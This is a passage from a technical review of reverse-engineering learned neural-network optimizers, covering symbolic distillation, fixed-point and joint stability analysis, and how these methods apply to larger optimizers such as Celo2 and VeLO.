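Here t is the step number, g is the latest gradient, and the sum runs over the 20 gradients in the window, each with its own constant cᵢ. The first factor falls about 40-fold between steps 1 and 100, like a learning-rate schedule. The sum acts like momentum, with tanh clipping each gradient. The function erfc(z) − 1 falls from 1 to −1 as z rises, so it clips the total again. The LSTM received no step number, so t must stand in for changes in its state.

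Zheng and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the updates that the formula accounts for. They measured it for both known and learned optimizers on two tasks, a ten-dimensional quadratic function with added cosine waves and a small digit classifier.

| Optimizer that produced the data | R², function with waves | R², digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, β = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
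| Adam, β₁ = β₂ = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| LSTM with raw gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| LSTM with normalised inputs | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Smaller LSTM with normalised and extra inputs | 0.94 | 0.94 |

In the Adam row, the search accounted for less than a third of the variation in the updates, even though Adam has a short exact formula. A low R² for a learned optimizer therefore does not prove that its rule is complicated, since the search may have missed a simple formula. In a separate check with gradients from a larger image classifier, the search reached an R² of 0.89 for a version of Adam, but the formula it found included some spurious terms.

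The high values in the last two rows also need careful interpretation, because those LSTMs received Adam's running averages, already divided by √v, as inputs. The inputs therefore already included momentum and scaling by past gradient size, and the formula only had to describe how the network combined them. The formula for the smallest LSTM was a weighted sum of its recent inputs, each clipped by tanh.

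The researchers also trained and distilled the optimizers on one digit classifier, then tested the formulas in their place on a deeper one. Replacing the smallest LSTM with its formula raised the loss only from 0.08 to 0.09. For an LSTM with raw gradients and an improved meta-training procedure, the loss rose from 0.19 to 0.33. This ranking agrees with the R² values, which is some evidence that R² measures something relevant to training.

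Different formulas can fit the same learned optimizer almost equally well. For the LSTM with raw gradients, the best formula on the digit classifier contained sinh and asinh and had an R² of 0.54, but the search also found a formula without them that had an R² of 0.53. There is therefore almost no reason to believe that the network computes anything like sinh. Meta-training the same LSTM design on three tasks also led to three quite different formulas, one close to gradient descent and another resembling Adam. The formula for the smallest LSTM, however, kept its form across tasks and random seeds.

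Zheng and colleagues then retuned the constants in the formula distilled from the smallest LSTM and used it to train ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters. The classifier reached 95.4% accuracy on a ten-class task, compared with 95.3% for the best version of gradient descent they tried. A simpler formula reached 93.5%, and one with twice the complexity score reached 12%, close to guessing. These results show that distillation can produce a useful optimizer, but not that the formula is faithful to the original LSTM. Retuning the constants made the formula a different optimizer, and the researchers did not run the LSTMs at this scale because the LSTMs need too much memory.

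Finkelstein and Brum (2026), in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, used genetic programming to search directly for formulas that train a network well, without imitating a learned optimizer. The formulas could use gradients, running averages and other quantities from familiar optimizers. They judged each formula by the error of a small network after ten passes through the data. In 25 of 30 combinations of target function and network, they found a formula that beat the best tuned standard optimizer. Four of the five failures involved the largest of the three networks.

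Such rules need no fidelity test, because the formula is the optimizer, but they can still be hard to understand. The best rules had no common form, and many different formulas performed about equally well. The formulas computed the new weight rather than a change to the old one, so they did not have to contain the old weight, and the four patterns that recurred across problems do not. A rule consisting only of such a pattern would overwrite a weight instead of correcting it, which might work for ten passes on one problem but is unlikely to work elsewhere. The baselines may also have been too weak, because in seven of the 30 cases the best standard optimizer used the largest learning rate that Finkelstein and Brum allowed, and a larger one might have done better.

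### Which tests the 2021 study made

*Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* supports some of its claims better than others. The table lists what the researchers did for each mechanism and the most useful test they did not report.

| Mechanism | Tests in the 2021 study | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, in the optimizer that matched tuned momentum | Ran the leading mode by itself | An error figure for the match |
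| Momentum, in the four main optimizers | Computed eigenvalues; moved the state along modes and plotted the update curve | Running the leading modes in place of the optimizer |
| Clipping | Compared update curves with recorded gradients; checked other states; repeated the MNIST curve with other seeds | Removing the clipping |
| Learning-rate schedule | Ran the optimizer on zero gradients | Cancelling the schedule in real runs |
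| Lower learning rate after large gradients | Held the gradient constant and plotted the update curve at each fixed point | Blocking the change of learning rate in real runs |
| Different learning rates by layer and parameter type | Averaged states within groups; compared gradient sizes | Changing the gradients of one group |

The researchers intervened by moving the state along a mode, and the update curve shifted as the momentum account predicts. But they measured only the next update, so the result does not show how much the mode contributes over a whole run. There is also little evidence from repetition, because the only reported comparison across seeds concerns the MNIST curve that bends back. Still, the mechanisms were similar across tasks and network sizes, which makes it less likely that they are an accident of one training run.

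The largest gap is in explaining how the mechanisms combine, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack an overall picture. The order in which two mechanisms are applied can greatly change the result. Suppose an optimizer with β = 0.9 and a clipping limit of 1 receives a single gradient of 100. If it clips the gradient before adding it to the momentum sum, the total movement is 10 times the learning rate. If it clips the sum instead, the update stays at the limit for 44 steps, and the total movement is about 54 times the learning rate.

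The published measurements suggest that the optimizer clips the gradient before adding it to the stored momentum. With this order, momentum shifts the update curve vertically, and the curve flattens at the same gradient values in every state. If the optimizer clipped the sum instead, momentum would shift the curve sideways, and those values would move with it. The 2021 study found vertical shifts, and the curve flattened at consistent gradient values throughout the state space.

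The schedule and the response to large gradients are harder to combine. On linear regression, the schedule lowers the learning rate late in a run. But the gradients are also shrinking then, which should raise the rate as the state returns to the middle of the S-curve. Because the two effects were measured separately, we cannot tell which is larger at a given step.

The researchers suggest that symbolic regression or a similar method could extract a compact optimizer from the mechanisms. Building one by hand from the measured momentum modes, update curve, schedule and S-curve is more direct. The analyst would replay recorded gradients through it, run it on new test problems, and then remove one mechanism at a time from both it and the original. If removing a mechanism changes both optimizers' updates by similar amounts, the account of how that mechanism interacts with the rest is probably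 right.

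## Stability of the optimizer and the trained model together

Replaying recorded gradients can show that a reduced system computes the right updates, but it removes the feedback in real training, where each update moves the parameter and so changes the next gradient. Linearising the optimizer's state alone treats the gradient as an outside input, so it shows where the state settles but not whether training converges.

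### The joint linear system

The simplest loss with feedback is a·x²/2, whose gradient is ax. The number a is the curvature. Putting g = ax into the linear approximation around the zero-gradient fixed point, and assuming that w·h* is zero, gives

d(k+1) = J d(k) + a b x(k)

x(k+1) = x(k) + w·J d(k) + a (w·b) x(k)

The second line adds the readout of the new state to the parameter. For a state of 256 numbers, the two lines together form a 257-by-257 matrix. Training on this loss converges from every starting point if all the eigenvalues of that matrix have a magnitude below 1.

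For momentum, J = β, b = 1 and w = −α, and the joint eigenvalues are the solutions of

z² − (1 + β − αa)z + β = 0

Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč (2026), in *Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics*, show that heavy-ball momentum converges on a quadratic loss exactly when 0 < αa < 2(1 + β), where α is the step size, a the curvature and β the momentum coefficient. With α = 0.1, the curvature must be below 38 when β = 0.9 and below 20 without momentum.

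| Curvature a | Joint eigenvalues | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.989 and 0.910 | slow, steady approach |
| 1 | 0.9 ± 0.3i, magnitude 0.949 | damped oscillation |
| 38 | −1 and −0.9 | oscillation of constant size |
| 40 | −1.5 and −0.6 | each swing 50% larger than the last |

The optimizer's own eigenvalue is 0.9 in every row, so its fixed point at zero gradient is stable. Training still diverges at a curvature of 40, which shows that a stable fixed point of the optimizer does not imply stable training.

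The classical tuning of momentum puts training very close to the stability limit. For curvatures between μ and L, the formulas quoted earlier put the limit at a curvature of exactly L + μ. If the curvatures run from 0.001 to 1, the limit is 1.001, a margin of 0.1%. One linear-regression optimizer in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* matched this tuning, so its margin on its own task should be about as small. We can't tell how small the margin is from the optimizer's leading eigenvalue alone.

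If several parameters all have the same J, b and w, the analyst can apply the test to each eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the 2021 MNIST optimizer, parameters settle at different states with different learning rates, so the problem does not split into one test per eigenvalue. The full joint system has about 21 million dimensions (82,250 parameters with 257 numbers each), and the matrix of its linearisation is too large to store. Automatic differentiation can still multiply that matrix by a vector, and repeated multiplication estimates the largest eigenvalue.

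### Small modes can move the limit

If the optimizer has modes with eigenvalues λ_j and weights c_j, the joint eigenvalues solve

z − 1 = a × (c₁z/(z − λ₁) + c₂z/(z − λ₂) + …)

Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, derive an equivalent equation for any optimizer whose update is a weighted sum of past gradients.

The earlier two-mode example of linearisation shows why the analyst should keep the small modes here. Its slow mode has λ = 0.9 and c = −0.011, and its fast mode has λ = 0.2 and c = +0.001. Dropping the fast mode changes the long-run response to a steady gradient by only about 1%, but it raises the predicted curvature limit from about 131 to 345.

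The fast mode slightly weakens the immediate response to a gradient, so a larger share of each correction arrives late and pushes the parameter past the minimum. At the stability limit, a pair of complex eigenvalues reaches magnitude 1 at angles of about ±72 degrees, so the parameter oscillates with a period of five steps instead of jumping back and forth at every step. Checking only for an eigenvalue of −1 would miss this and give a limit of 404.

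### Stability conditions for a learned update

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, used eigenvalues of the training dynamics to design a more stable learned optimizer. Their noisy quadratic model has the loss

½(x − ξ)ᵀH(x − ξ)

Here x holds all the parameters, H is a fixed matrix of curvatures, and ξ is a minimum that moves at random from step to step, as it does when each minibatch contains different data. The optimizer has no memory and subtracts αg + Pg from the parameters, where αg is the ordinary gradient descent step and P is a matrix learned in meta-training. Each step multiplies the parameters by A = I − (αI + P)H and adds noise. The expected loss stays finite however long the run if every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1, but grows without limit if any has magnitude above 1.

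Their Theorem 1 guarantees that no eigenvalue of A exceeds 1 in magnitude if

−α ≤ λ_min(P) and λ_max(P) ≤ 2/λ_max(H) − α

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The lower bound rules out steps uphill, and the upper bound rules out overshoot that grows.

Suppose the largest curvature is 10. Without the gradient descent term, the eigenvalues of P must lie between 0 and 0.2. With α = 0.1, they must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. This range has the same width but is centred on zero, which helps at the start of meta-training, when a network with random weights is about as likely to move uphill as downhill. However, it leaves less room for large learned steps.

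The theorem as printed needs one more condition. It allows any diagonalisable P with real eigenvalues, but the proof also requires αI + P to be positive semidefinite, which follows from the lower bound only if P is symmetric. For example, let α = 0, let P have rows (0.1, 2) and (0, 0.2), and let H have rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Both bounds hold, but A has an eigenvalue of about 1.68. If the optimizer treats each parameter separately, P is diagonal and therefore symmetric, so the problem does not arise.

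In this model, instability causes the exponential growth of the meta-training gradient described earlier. The loss at step t is a polynomial of degree 2t in A, so its derivative with respect to P has degree 2t − 1. With one parameter, the derivative at step 200 contains A³⁹⁹, which is about 10⁻⁹ for A = 0.95 and 3 × 10⁸ for A = 1.05. The variance of the derivative grows in the same way. The meta-training gradient is therefore least reliable when it is needed to stabilize an unstable optimizer.

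Harrison and colleagues confirmed this on a two-parameter quadratic. Meta-training came close to the optimum in under 1,000 iterations when α was well chosen, but it could take 100 times as long or fail when α was poorly chosen.

### The STAR optimizer

The researchers then modified an existing learned optimizer, a per-parameter network with 197 weights and two hidden layers of four units each. They called the result STAR, for "stabilized through ample regularization".

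They first added a descent term that combines Adam and aggregated momentum. An extra network output, which needs five more weights, sets the size of this term. In principle the network could instead cancel the unwanted part of a fixed term, but cancellation magnifies errors. If the fixed term contributes 0.1 and the best total is 0.02, the network has to output −0.08, and a 10% error in that output changes the total by 40%. The same percentage error in a direct multiplier changes the total by 10%.

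Weight decay during meta-training keeps the optimizer's own weights small, which discourages steps that exceed the upper bound. The researchers also divided the optimizer's output by a running estimate of gradient size, as Adam does. In the quadratic model, the ideal version of this scaling replaces 2/λ_max(H) in the upper bound with 2/√λ_max(H). When the largest curvature, λ_max(H), is 100, this term rises from 0.02 to 0.2.

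STAR's only memory is running averages with fixed decays, as in the original network, so meta-training cannot push the optimizer's own eigenvalues above 1. The joint system can still diverge, as the momentum example shows. Harrison and colleagues note that an optimizer with memory needs a joint analysis, but they leave the analysis of expressive recurrent optimizers to future work. Theorem 1 motivates STAR's design but does not prove that STAR is stable.

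In the main experiment, STAR was meta-trained on a single task, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units that classifies Fashion-MNIST images, in runs of 2,000 steps. It was then applied to 16 other tasks. One was to train a transformer language model with 175 times as many parameters for five times as many steps. STAR kept reducing the loss on this task, while the unmodified optimizer diverged. The unmodified optimizer was unstable on almost all of the other tasks too. With a suitable weight decay, STAR performed about as well as Adam with a tuned learning rate, and occasionally much better.

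It is less clear how much of this success comes from the learned part. The researchers tested a simpler optimizer that kept the descent term and its learned multiplier but dropped the rest of the network's output. Neither this version nor STAR was consistently better across the 16 tasks, so much of the stability may come from Adam and aggregated momentum. Removing the descent term slowed meta-training and worsened its results, while removing the output scaling had mixed effects on new tasks. The best weight decay also varied between tasks, and some random seeds still produced optimizers that diverged or oscillated at a high loss.

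### Divergence beyond the training horizon

The unmodified optimizer also failed on a task used in its meta-training. When training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, it worked for 2,000 steps, the length of its meta-training runs, and then diverged. STAR remained stable for almost 100 times as many steps as in meta-training.

A joint eigenvalue slightly above 1 would explain such a failure. An eigenvalue of 1.001 multiplies a small disturbance by about 7 in 2,000 steps, which hardly affects the average loss if the disturbance starts tiny. In 20,000 steps it multiplies the disturbance by nearly 500 million. Another possible cause is the step-count input, which leaves the range seen in meta-training after step 2,000. To separate the two, the analyst can freeze the step count at 2,000 and continue the run. If training still diverges, the step-count input is not the cause.

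Metz and colleagues meta-trained VeLO mostly on runs of 200 to 20,000 steps and tested it on runs of up to 100,000. It worked well on some tasks, but on others the loss rose and fell in ways that suggested instability. Capping the target length given to the optimizer at 10,000 steps made training more stable. Further meta-training on longer runs also helped.

Huang and colleagues tried to focus meta-training on the part of a run where failures occur. They stored the state at which a run reached its lowest loss and started 80% of new runs from a stored state. Used alone, this made meta-training unstable, because the optimizer was trained on the difficult late steps before it could handle them, which produced large, noisy gradients. They therefore had the optimizer imitate AdamW at first and gradually withdrew this guidance.

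They applied the combined method to the same small network design that STAR started from. In 50,000-step runs on ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from 32.1% to 75.2% and that of a ResNet-50 from 65.3% to 74.1%. On a small language model, imitation alone helped a great deal, and the advantage of adding stored states grew late in the run. This growth is better evidence than the ImageNet results that stored states improve long-run behaviour.

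None of these methods guarantees convergence. *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees* (Martin, Manchester and Furieri, 2025) obtains a guarantee by starting from an algorithm that provably converges at an exponential rate and adding a learned term that must also decay exponentially. Under mild conditions, every algorithm that converges at the same rate can be written in this form.

The guarantee requires a class of losses on which the baseline is known to converge, and there is generally no such class for neural networks. The guarantee can also be weak. For gradient descent, the proof uses a smoothness constant L and a constant μ that measures how reliably the gradient points away from the solution. If L is 1,000 times μ, the proof guarantees only that each step shrinks the distance to the solution by 0.00005%.

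### What a fixed quadratic leaves out

On most losses, curvature changes as the parameter moves. Each step then multiplies the joint system by a different matrix, and a product of different matrices can grow even if repeating any one of them would shrink every displacement. Lessard and colleagues found a strongly convex function on which momentum, with the best settings for quadratics, cycles endlessly. Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč prove that these settings guarantee convergence on smooth, strongly convex losses only if the ratio of largest to smallest curvature is below 9 + 4√5, or about 17.9. The earlier example has curvatures from 0.001 to 1, a ratio of 1,000. Every fixed curvature in that range passes the joint test, but training diverges on some loss whose curvature varies within the range.

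*Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method* (Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut, 2023) proves that, for any constant step size and momentum coefficient, the heavy-ball method either loses momentum's speed advantage on quadratics or fails to converge on some smooth, strongly convex function.

Nonlinearity in the optimizer can limit how far an instability grows. For example, if gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients clipped at 1 runs on a quadratic with curvature 40, the joint test predicts exponential growth. But clipping limits each step to 0.1, so the parameter can bounce between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. The GRU optimizers of the 2021 study also have bounded updates, so instability near a minimum may appear as a loss that stops falling instead of one that diverges.

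Noise in the curvature is missing too. In the model of Harrison and colleagues, minibatches shift the minimum but all have the same H. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, let the curvature vary from batch to batch with mean a and variance σ². For one parameter, the largest stable learning rate α satisfies

1/α = a/(2(1 + β)) + σ²/(2a(1 − β))

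With α = 0.1 and noise σ equal to the mean curvature a, momentum with β = 0.9 is stable only up to a = 1.9, while plain gradient descent is stable up to a = 10. Without noise, the limits are 38 and 20 respectively, so this much noise reverses the effect of momentum on stability.

Training runs on small image classifiers agreed with the formula. Andreyev and colleagues measured the curvature of each minibatch's loss along its own gradient, averaged over minibatches. This average rose and then levelled off near 2(1 + β)/α for large batches and near 2(1 − β)/α for small ones. Raising the learning rate partway through a run, or switching to smaller batches, made the loss spike before training settled again. With small batches, raising β had the same effect. The researchers have not proved that this measure of curvature determines stability under momentum.

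### Training near the stability limit

The curvature levels off because training tends to raise it until it reaches the limit. Cohen and colleagues documented this for gradient descent in 2021 and called it the edge of stability. Training does not then diverge, because the oscillation that begins above the limit lowers the curvature again. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) outlines this explanation, which comes from Damian and colleagues. For example, in the loss ½yx², the curvature in the x direction is y, and the gradient with respect to y is x²/2, so y barely changes while x is near zero. If y passes the limit, x oscillates with growing swings, and gradient descent reduces y until x settles down.

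Language models also often train near the stability limit. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they froze the local quadratic approximation, simulated further training on it at several learning rates, and recorded the lowest rate at which the simulation diverged. At many checkpoints, that rate was close to the one in use. Training moved away from the limit when batches were small or after a large enough cut in the learning rate.

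A naive joint test would have classified all these runs as unstable, because the Hessians had some negative eigenvalues and negative curvature makes the frozen quadratic diverge at any learning rate. In the momentum example, a = −1 gives a joint eigenvalue of 1.32. Cai and colleagues added just enough positive curvature to cancel the negative curvature before looking for the limit. An analyst of a learned optimizer would have to make the same correction.

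Even then, the limit is only a rough guide to where training settles. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee compared the predicted limit with the curvature that small networks reached under 13 optimizers. The typical ratio of actual curvature to the limit ranged from 0.79 to 21. It was highest for AdaGrad and close to 1 for momentum and Adam. The prediction assumes that updates keep pointing in the direction of greatest curvature, but they don't have to. A measure based on curvature along the actual update removed most of the differences between optimizers.

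How much an optimizer's memory matters also depends on how close training is to the stability limit. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same network with ten optimizers that had different kinds of memory, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1. They rescaled each learning rate by the optimizer's total response to a steady gradient, which is 1/(1 − β) for momentum. The loss and curvature curves then almost coincided at low and moderate rates and separated only near the limit. For a learned optimizer without adaptive scaling, this suggests that far from the limit only the total response, the sum of c_j/(1 − λ_j) over its modes, affects training. A list of its momentum timescales would then explain little about its performance there.

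The analyst therefore needs to know how close a learned optimizer's runs come to the stability limit. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that doesn't require computing the Hessian. It scales one proposed update up or down until the update just begins to raise the loss, which usually takes five or six loss evaluations. Kalra and colleagues used it on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The check works for any update rule, but it covers only one step, and momentum can move a parameter in a direction that raises the loss for a few steps even in a stable run.

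Multiplying the readout w by a factor s partway through a run tests how close the optimizer and model together are to instability. In the linear approximation, this changes the joint eigenvalues exactly as multiplying every curvature by s would. If the loss spikes at s = 1.1, the run was within about 10% of its stability limit, but if it doesn't spike even at s = 3, the limit was probably far away.

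## Applying the methods to large learned optimizers

The optimizers in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* suited fixed-point analysis because every parameter had its own copy of the same recurrent network, the gradient was the only input, and the largest target problem had 82,250 parameters. Later learned optimizers lack one or more of these properties. In 2022, Metz and colleagues listed reverse-engineering VeLO as an open question. None of the papers on the newer optimizers discussed below reports a fixed-point analysis.

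### Three kinds of size

An optimizer can be large because it stores many numbers for each parameter. The 2021 GRUs store 256, more than most of their successors, and their full Jacobian still has only 65,536 entries. With a state of 10,000 numbers, the Jacobian would have 100 million entries, and finding all its eigenvalues would take about 60,000 times as long, because the time grows with the cube of the state's size. The analyst would then have to compute only the slowest few modes.

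Larger optimizers can also have more inputs and more links between parameters. If an optimizer normalises gradients across a whole tensor (an array of parameters, such as one layer's weight matrix), each parameter's update depends on every gradient in that tensor. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with four stored numbers per weight, a single update curve depends on a state of four million numbers. Sweeping one gradient still gives a curve, but the curve changes with the other values in the tensor. The analyst can freeze the shared quantities at recorded values, sweep the gradient, and study separately how the shared quantities change.

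The optimizer's update rule stays the same on a larger target model, but recording and repeating whole runs takes too much storage and computation. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the 2021 GRU would need 1.3 terabytes for its state in single precision, compared with about 10 gigabytes for Adam. Recording only a sample of the parameters solves much of this problem, since the gradients of 10,000 parameters over 100,000 steps fit into 4 gigabytes. If the optimizer runs separately on each parameter, replaying these gradients reproduces the sampled updates exactly. In a coupled optimizer, the analyst also has to record the shared quantities.

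### Celo2: a learned readout on a fixed memory

Many recent designs have no learned memory. They keep running averages with fixed decays and pass them to a small network. The state in *Celo2* contains three averages of the gradient with decays of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, an average of the squared gradient with a decay of 0.95, and averages of squared gradients for the rows and columns of each weight matrix.

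We can find the fixed points of such a memory without a search. As in Adam, the averages settle at g* and g*² under a constant gradient g*, and the eigenvalues are the decays, regardless of meta-training. This memory cannot contain a line attractor, a saddle or a learned path from a trained starting state, so a zero-gradient test would reveal nothing about what the optimizer learned.

Everything Celo2 learns is in its readout, a network with two hidden layers of eight ReLU units that takes the gradient, the parameter and the averages as inputs and outputs one number. Each of the 16 units is either on or off, which allows at most 65,536 patterns, and within one pattern the output is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Part of that sum is a weighted combination of the gradient and its three averages, as in aggregated momentum. An analyst could record the pattern for each sampled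 parameter during a real run and list the weights for the most common patterns. If a few patterns cover most updates, the learned network amounts to a few simple rules and the conditions for switching between them.

Celo2 normalises each input by dividing it by its root mean square over the tensor, after adding 10⁻⁹ to the mean square. Rescaling all the gradients therefore has little effect on the normalised inputs as long as the gradients are large. The added constant starts to dominate when the gradients' root mean square falls to around 0.006 for the inputs that average squared gradients, and to around 0.00003 for the gradient and its own averages. A linear approximation at zero gradient would describe the readout only for very small gradients, so the analyst should linearise it at recorded inputs instead.

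Celo2 also rescales the finished update so that its root mean square over the tensor equals the learning rate set by the user. The network therefore controls only how the step is distributed within a tensor, and a larger share for one parameter leaves less for the others. Freezing the input normalisers and measuring the network's output before this rescaling isolates the learned rule.

For weight matrices, there is another operation in between. Newton–Schulz orthogonalisation makes the singular values of the update matrix nearly equal, where a singular value measures how strongly the matrix acts along one of its main directions. After an initial rescaling, each of five steps replaces every singular value s with

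3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

This operation maps singular values of 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.68 and 0.71. It has a known formula, so it needs no reverse engineering, but it erases much of what the network computed. A feature of the learned rule that changes only the singular values has almost no effect on the final update.

A comparison in the *Celo2* paper suggests that the learned part of an optimizer may contribute little on some tasks. The paper tested Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that orthogonalises ordinary momentum, against a version of Celo2 that differed only in orthogonalising the output of its learned network instead. Each had a separately tuned learning rate. On a language model with 124 million parameters, Celo2 had the lower validation loss for most of the run, but the final losses were nearly equal, at 3.3559 and 3.3564.

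Celo2-base is a better subject for analysis, since it omits the orthogonalisation and applies the learned rule to every parameter. The full Celo2 leaves one-dimensional tensors and embeddings to AdamW, so an analysis of its learned rule would not cover the whole model. Celo2-base was also stable on the 124-million-parameter model.

The full optimizer stably trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, about a million times larger than the models used in meta-training. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Normalisation probably helps by keeping the network's inputs close to their range in meta-training. In tests of Celo2-base on a 30-million-parameter language model, normalising the output during both meta-training and use gave a validation loss of 3.812, compared with 3.961 without it. Normalising the output only during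 use gave 3.992, so the benefit depends on the update rule that meta-training finds when normalisation is present.

### VeLO: a recurrent network for each tensor

VeLO keeps similar running averages but adds a learned memory for each tensor, held in a 512-unit LSTM. The LSTM receives statistics of the tensor's parameters and gradients, measures of whether the loss is falling, and the fraction of training completed. It outputs a step-size control and a list of mixing weights. The mixing weights combine a bank of meta-trained networks into one small network, with two hidden layers of four units, which computes the update for every parameter in that tensor.

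No single update function describes VeLO, because each gradient changes its tensor's statistics, which change the LSTM's state and so the update rule for the whole tensor. But if an analyst freezes the LSTM's outputs and the input normalisers, each tensor has one small network whose inputs the analyst can sweep. The analyst could also compare the mixing weights across tensors and steps. If the weights vary along only two or three principal components, a few update curves can represent VeLO's rules.

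The LSTM itself is small enough for the original method. Its state has 1,024 numbers, 512 for the hidden state and 512 for the cell state, so its full Jacobian has about a million entries. The analyst can hold a tensor's inputs constant at the values recorded at one step of a real run, find the fixed points, and compare the LSTM's outputs there with its outputs at that step. If they match, the LSTM is acting almost as a direct function of its current inputs; otherwise, its outputs also depend on its memory of earlier steps.

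VeLO also passes information between tensors. Before the LSTMs run, it computes 512 features for each tensor, takes the largest value of each feature across all tensors, and adds these maxima to every LSTM's input. Each maximum comes from a single tensor, so the analyst can record which tensor supplies each one. Replacing the maxima with constants during a run would test how much this exchange contributes to training.

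Metz and colleagues found that VeLO's step sizes differed by up to six orders of magnitude between tensors. Their formula for the update offers a way to explain this:

Δp = 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 c) · ‖p‖

Here d is the small network's output, c is the LSTM's step-size control and ‖p‖ is the length of the tensor's parameter vector. The logarithm of the step size is a sum with one term for each factor. The control c would have to vary by about 13,800 to produce six orders of magnitude by itself, so d and ‖p‖ may explain much of the range. The printed formula can't be complete, because it leaves out a second output of the small network and would never move a bias vector that starts at zero. An analyst should take the rule from the released code.

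*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that VeLO also needs the total number of training steps to initialise its state. The decay rates of VeLO's loss averages depend on that number, so each planned run length gives a different transition map, and the analyst has to choose a length before looking for fixed points.

### An optimizer that recombines past gradients

The optimizer of Choi and colleagues has 37,389 trained weights but a very simple final step. For each group of parameters, the update is

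Δx = −s (a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ + …)

where each S is one of the stored gradient averages described earlier. A small attention network sets the weights a, which are never negative and add up to 1, and a scale s between 0 and 2. With these outputs frozen, the update is exactly linear in the stored gradients. The signs also rule out some behaviour in advance. An old gradient can never push a parameter in the opposite direction, as it can in an optimizer whose own modes oscillate.

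The memory works like a binary counter. The first slot holds the latest gradient, and older gradients move into slots that can average 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of them. When a full slot receives a new value, it passes its old average to the next slot, except for the last slot, which discards it. With six slots, the number of gradients in memory rises from 32 to 63 and drops back to 32 in a cycle of 32 steps.

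Because the transition map differs from one step to the next, the analyst has to linearise a whole 32-step cycle as one application of the map. Even then, the eigenvalues of the memory are all zero, because 63 zero gradients empty it completely. To describe this optimizer's momentum, the analyst can insert one small gradient and plot its effect on later updates, repeating this from several points in the cycle.

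The trained part is again the readout, and the analyst can study it by multiplying the newest gradient by factors from 0.1 to 10 and recording a and s. If a₁ falls as the newest gradient grows, the optimizer does something similar to clipping. The analyst would also need to change several slots together, because the attention network compares them. When Choi and colleagues removed the attention layers and repeated the meta-training, accuracy at classifying the nodes of one graph fell from 78.8% to 49.0%.

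Some parts of the optimizer may be simpler than they look. On the same task, one group's update size varied 13-fold while its scale s stayed between 0.7422 and 0.7426, so a constant could have replaced s there.

Differences between parameter groups also mattered little in one test. Choi and colleagues meta-trained the optimizer with many small groups, then applied it to a small image classifier with all parameters in one group, so that they shared the same weights. The average training loss rose only from 1.820 to 1.831, and the final test loss fell from 1.743 to 1.666. With a single group, an analyst can plot everything the network outputs during a run as a handful of curves.

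### GradMetaNet: a gradient for each example

All the optimizers described so far receive the average gradient of a batch. *GradMetaNet* (Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that receives each training example's gradient separately. It proves that some useful quantities, such as certain approximations of curvature, cannot be recovered from the average. For instance, gradients of 1 and 1 have the same average as gradients of 11 and −9, but the mean square is 1 for the first pair and 101 for the second.

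For such an optimizer, an update curve over the average gradient is not well defined, even with all stored numbers frozen. But the architecture makes it easy to freeze the extra features that the per-example network produces and sweep the average gradient as usual. Those features go to a second network, which also receives the average gradient, the parameters and several momentum averages. The second network's output is added to an ordinary momentum step.

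The reverse test keeps the average gradient unchanged and computes the extra features from a different batch at the same step. If training hardly changes, the features carry slowly changing information, such as curvature, rather than details of the current batch.

Per-example gradients can help a learned optimizer a great deal. Gelberg and colleagues measured speed by the number of steps, not the computing time, that each optimizer needed to reach Adam's best test loss. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, a learned optimizer without per-example gradients was 2.32 times as fast as Adam, and adding them raised this to 4.63. On a language model, the same change raised the factor only from 0.88 to 1.09. For reverse engineering, their most useful test problem is a two-parameter regression designed so that the curvature links the two parameters. It is small enough to compute the full joint Jacobian of optimizer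 and model.

### Eigenvalues without the full matrix

When a state is too large for a full Jacobian, the analyst can again use Jacobian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a few evaluations of the transition map. The simplest method is power iteration, in which the analyst repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Jacobian, rescaling it each time. The vector turns towards the slowest mode, and the factor by which each multiplication changes its length approaches the magnitude of that mode's eigenvalue.

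Convergence is slow when eigenvalues are close together, as they often are in optimizers. With leading eigenvalues of 0.999 and 0.99, it takes 77 multiplications to halve the share of the faster-decaying mode. Arnoldi's method combines all the vectors computed along the way, so it usually needs far fewer multiplications and finds several modes at once. Measuring how strongly gradients excite each mode also requires the left eigenvectors, which are found by multiplying by the transposed matrix instead.

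These products suit an optimizer with a large learned memory. They don't help with Celo2's memory alone, because the eigenvalue 0.999 occurs once for every parameter and power iteration would return an arbitrary mixture of the modes that share it.

For Celo2, the matrix of interest covers the optimizer and the trained model together. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, it has about 6.5 billion rows, because each parameter needs one row for itself and four for its averages. A single vector of that length takes 26 gigabytes, which a cluster can handle, but the full matrix would have 4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store.

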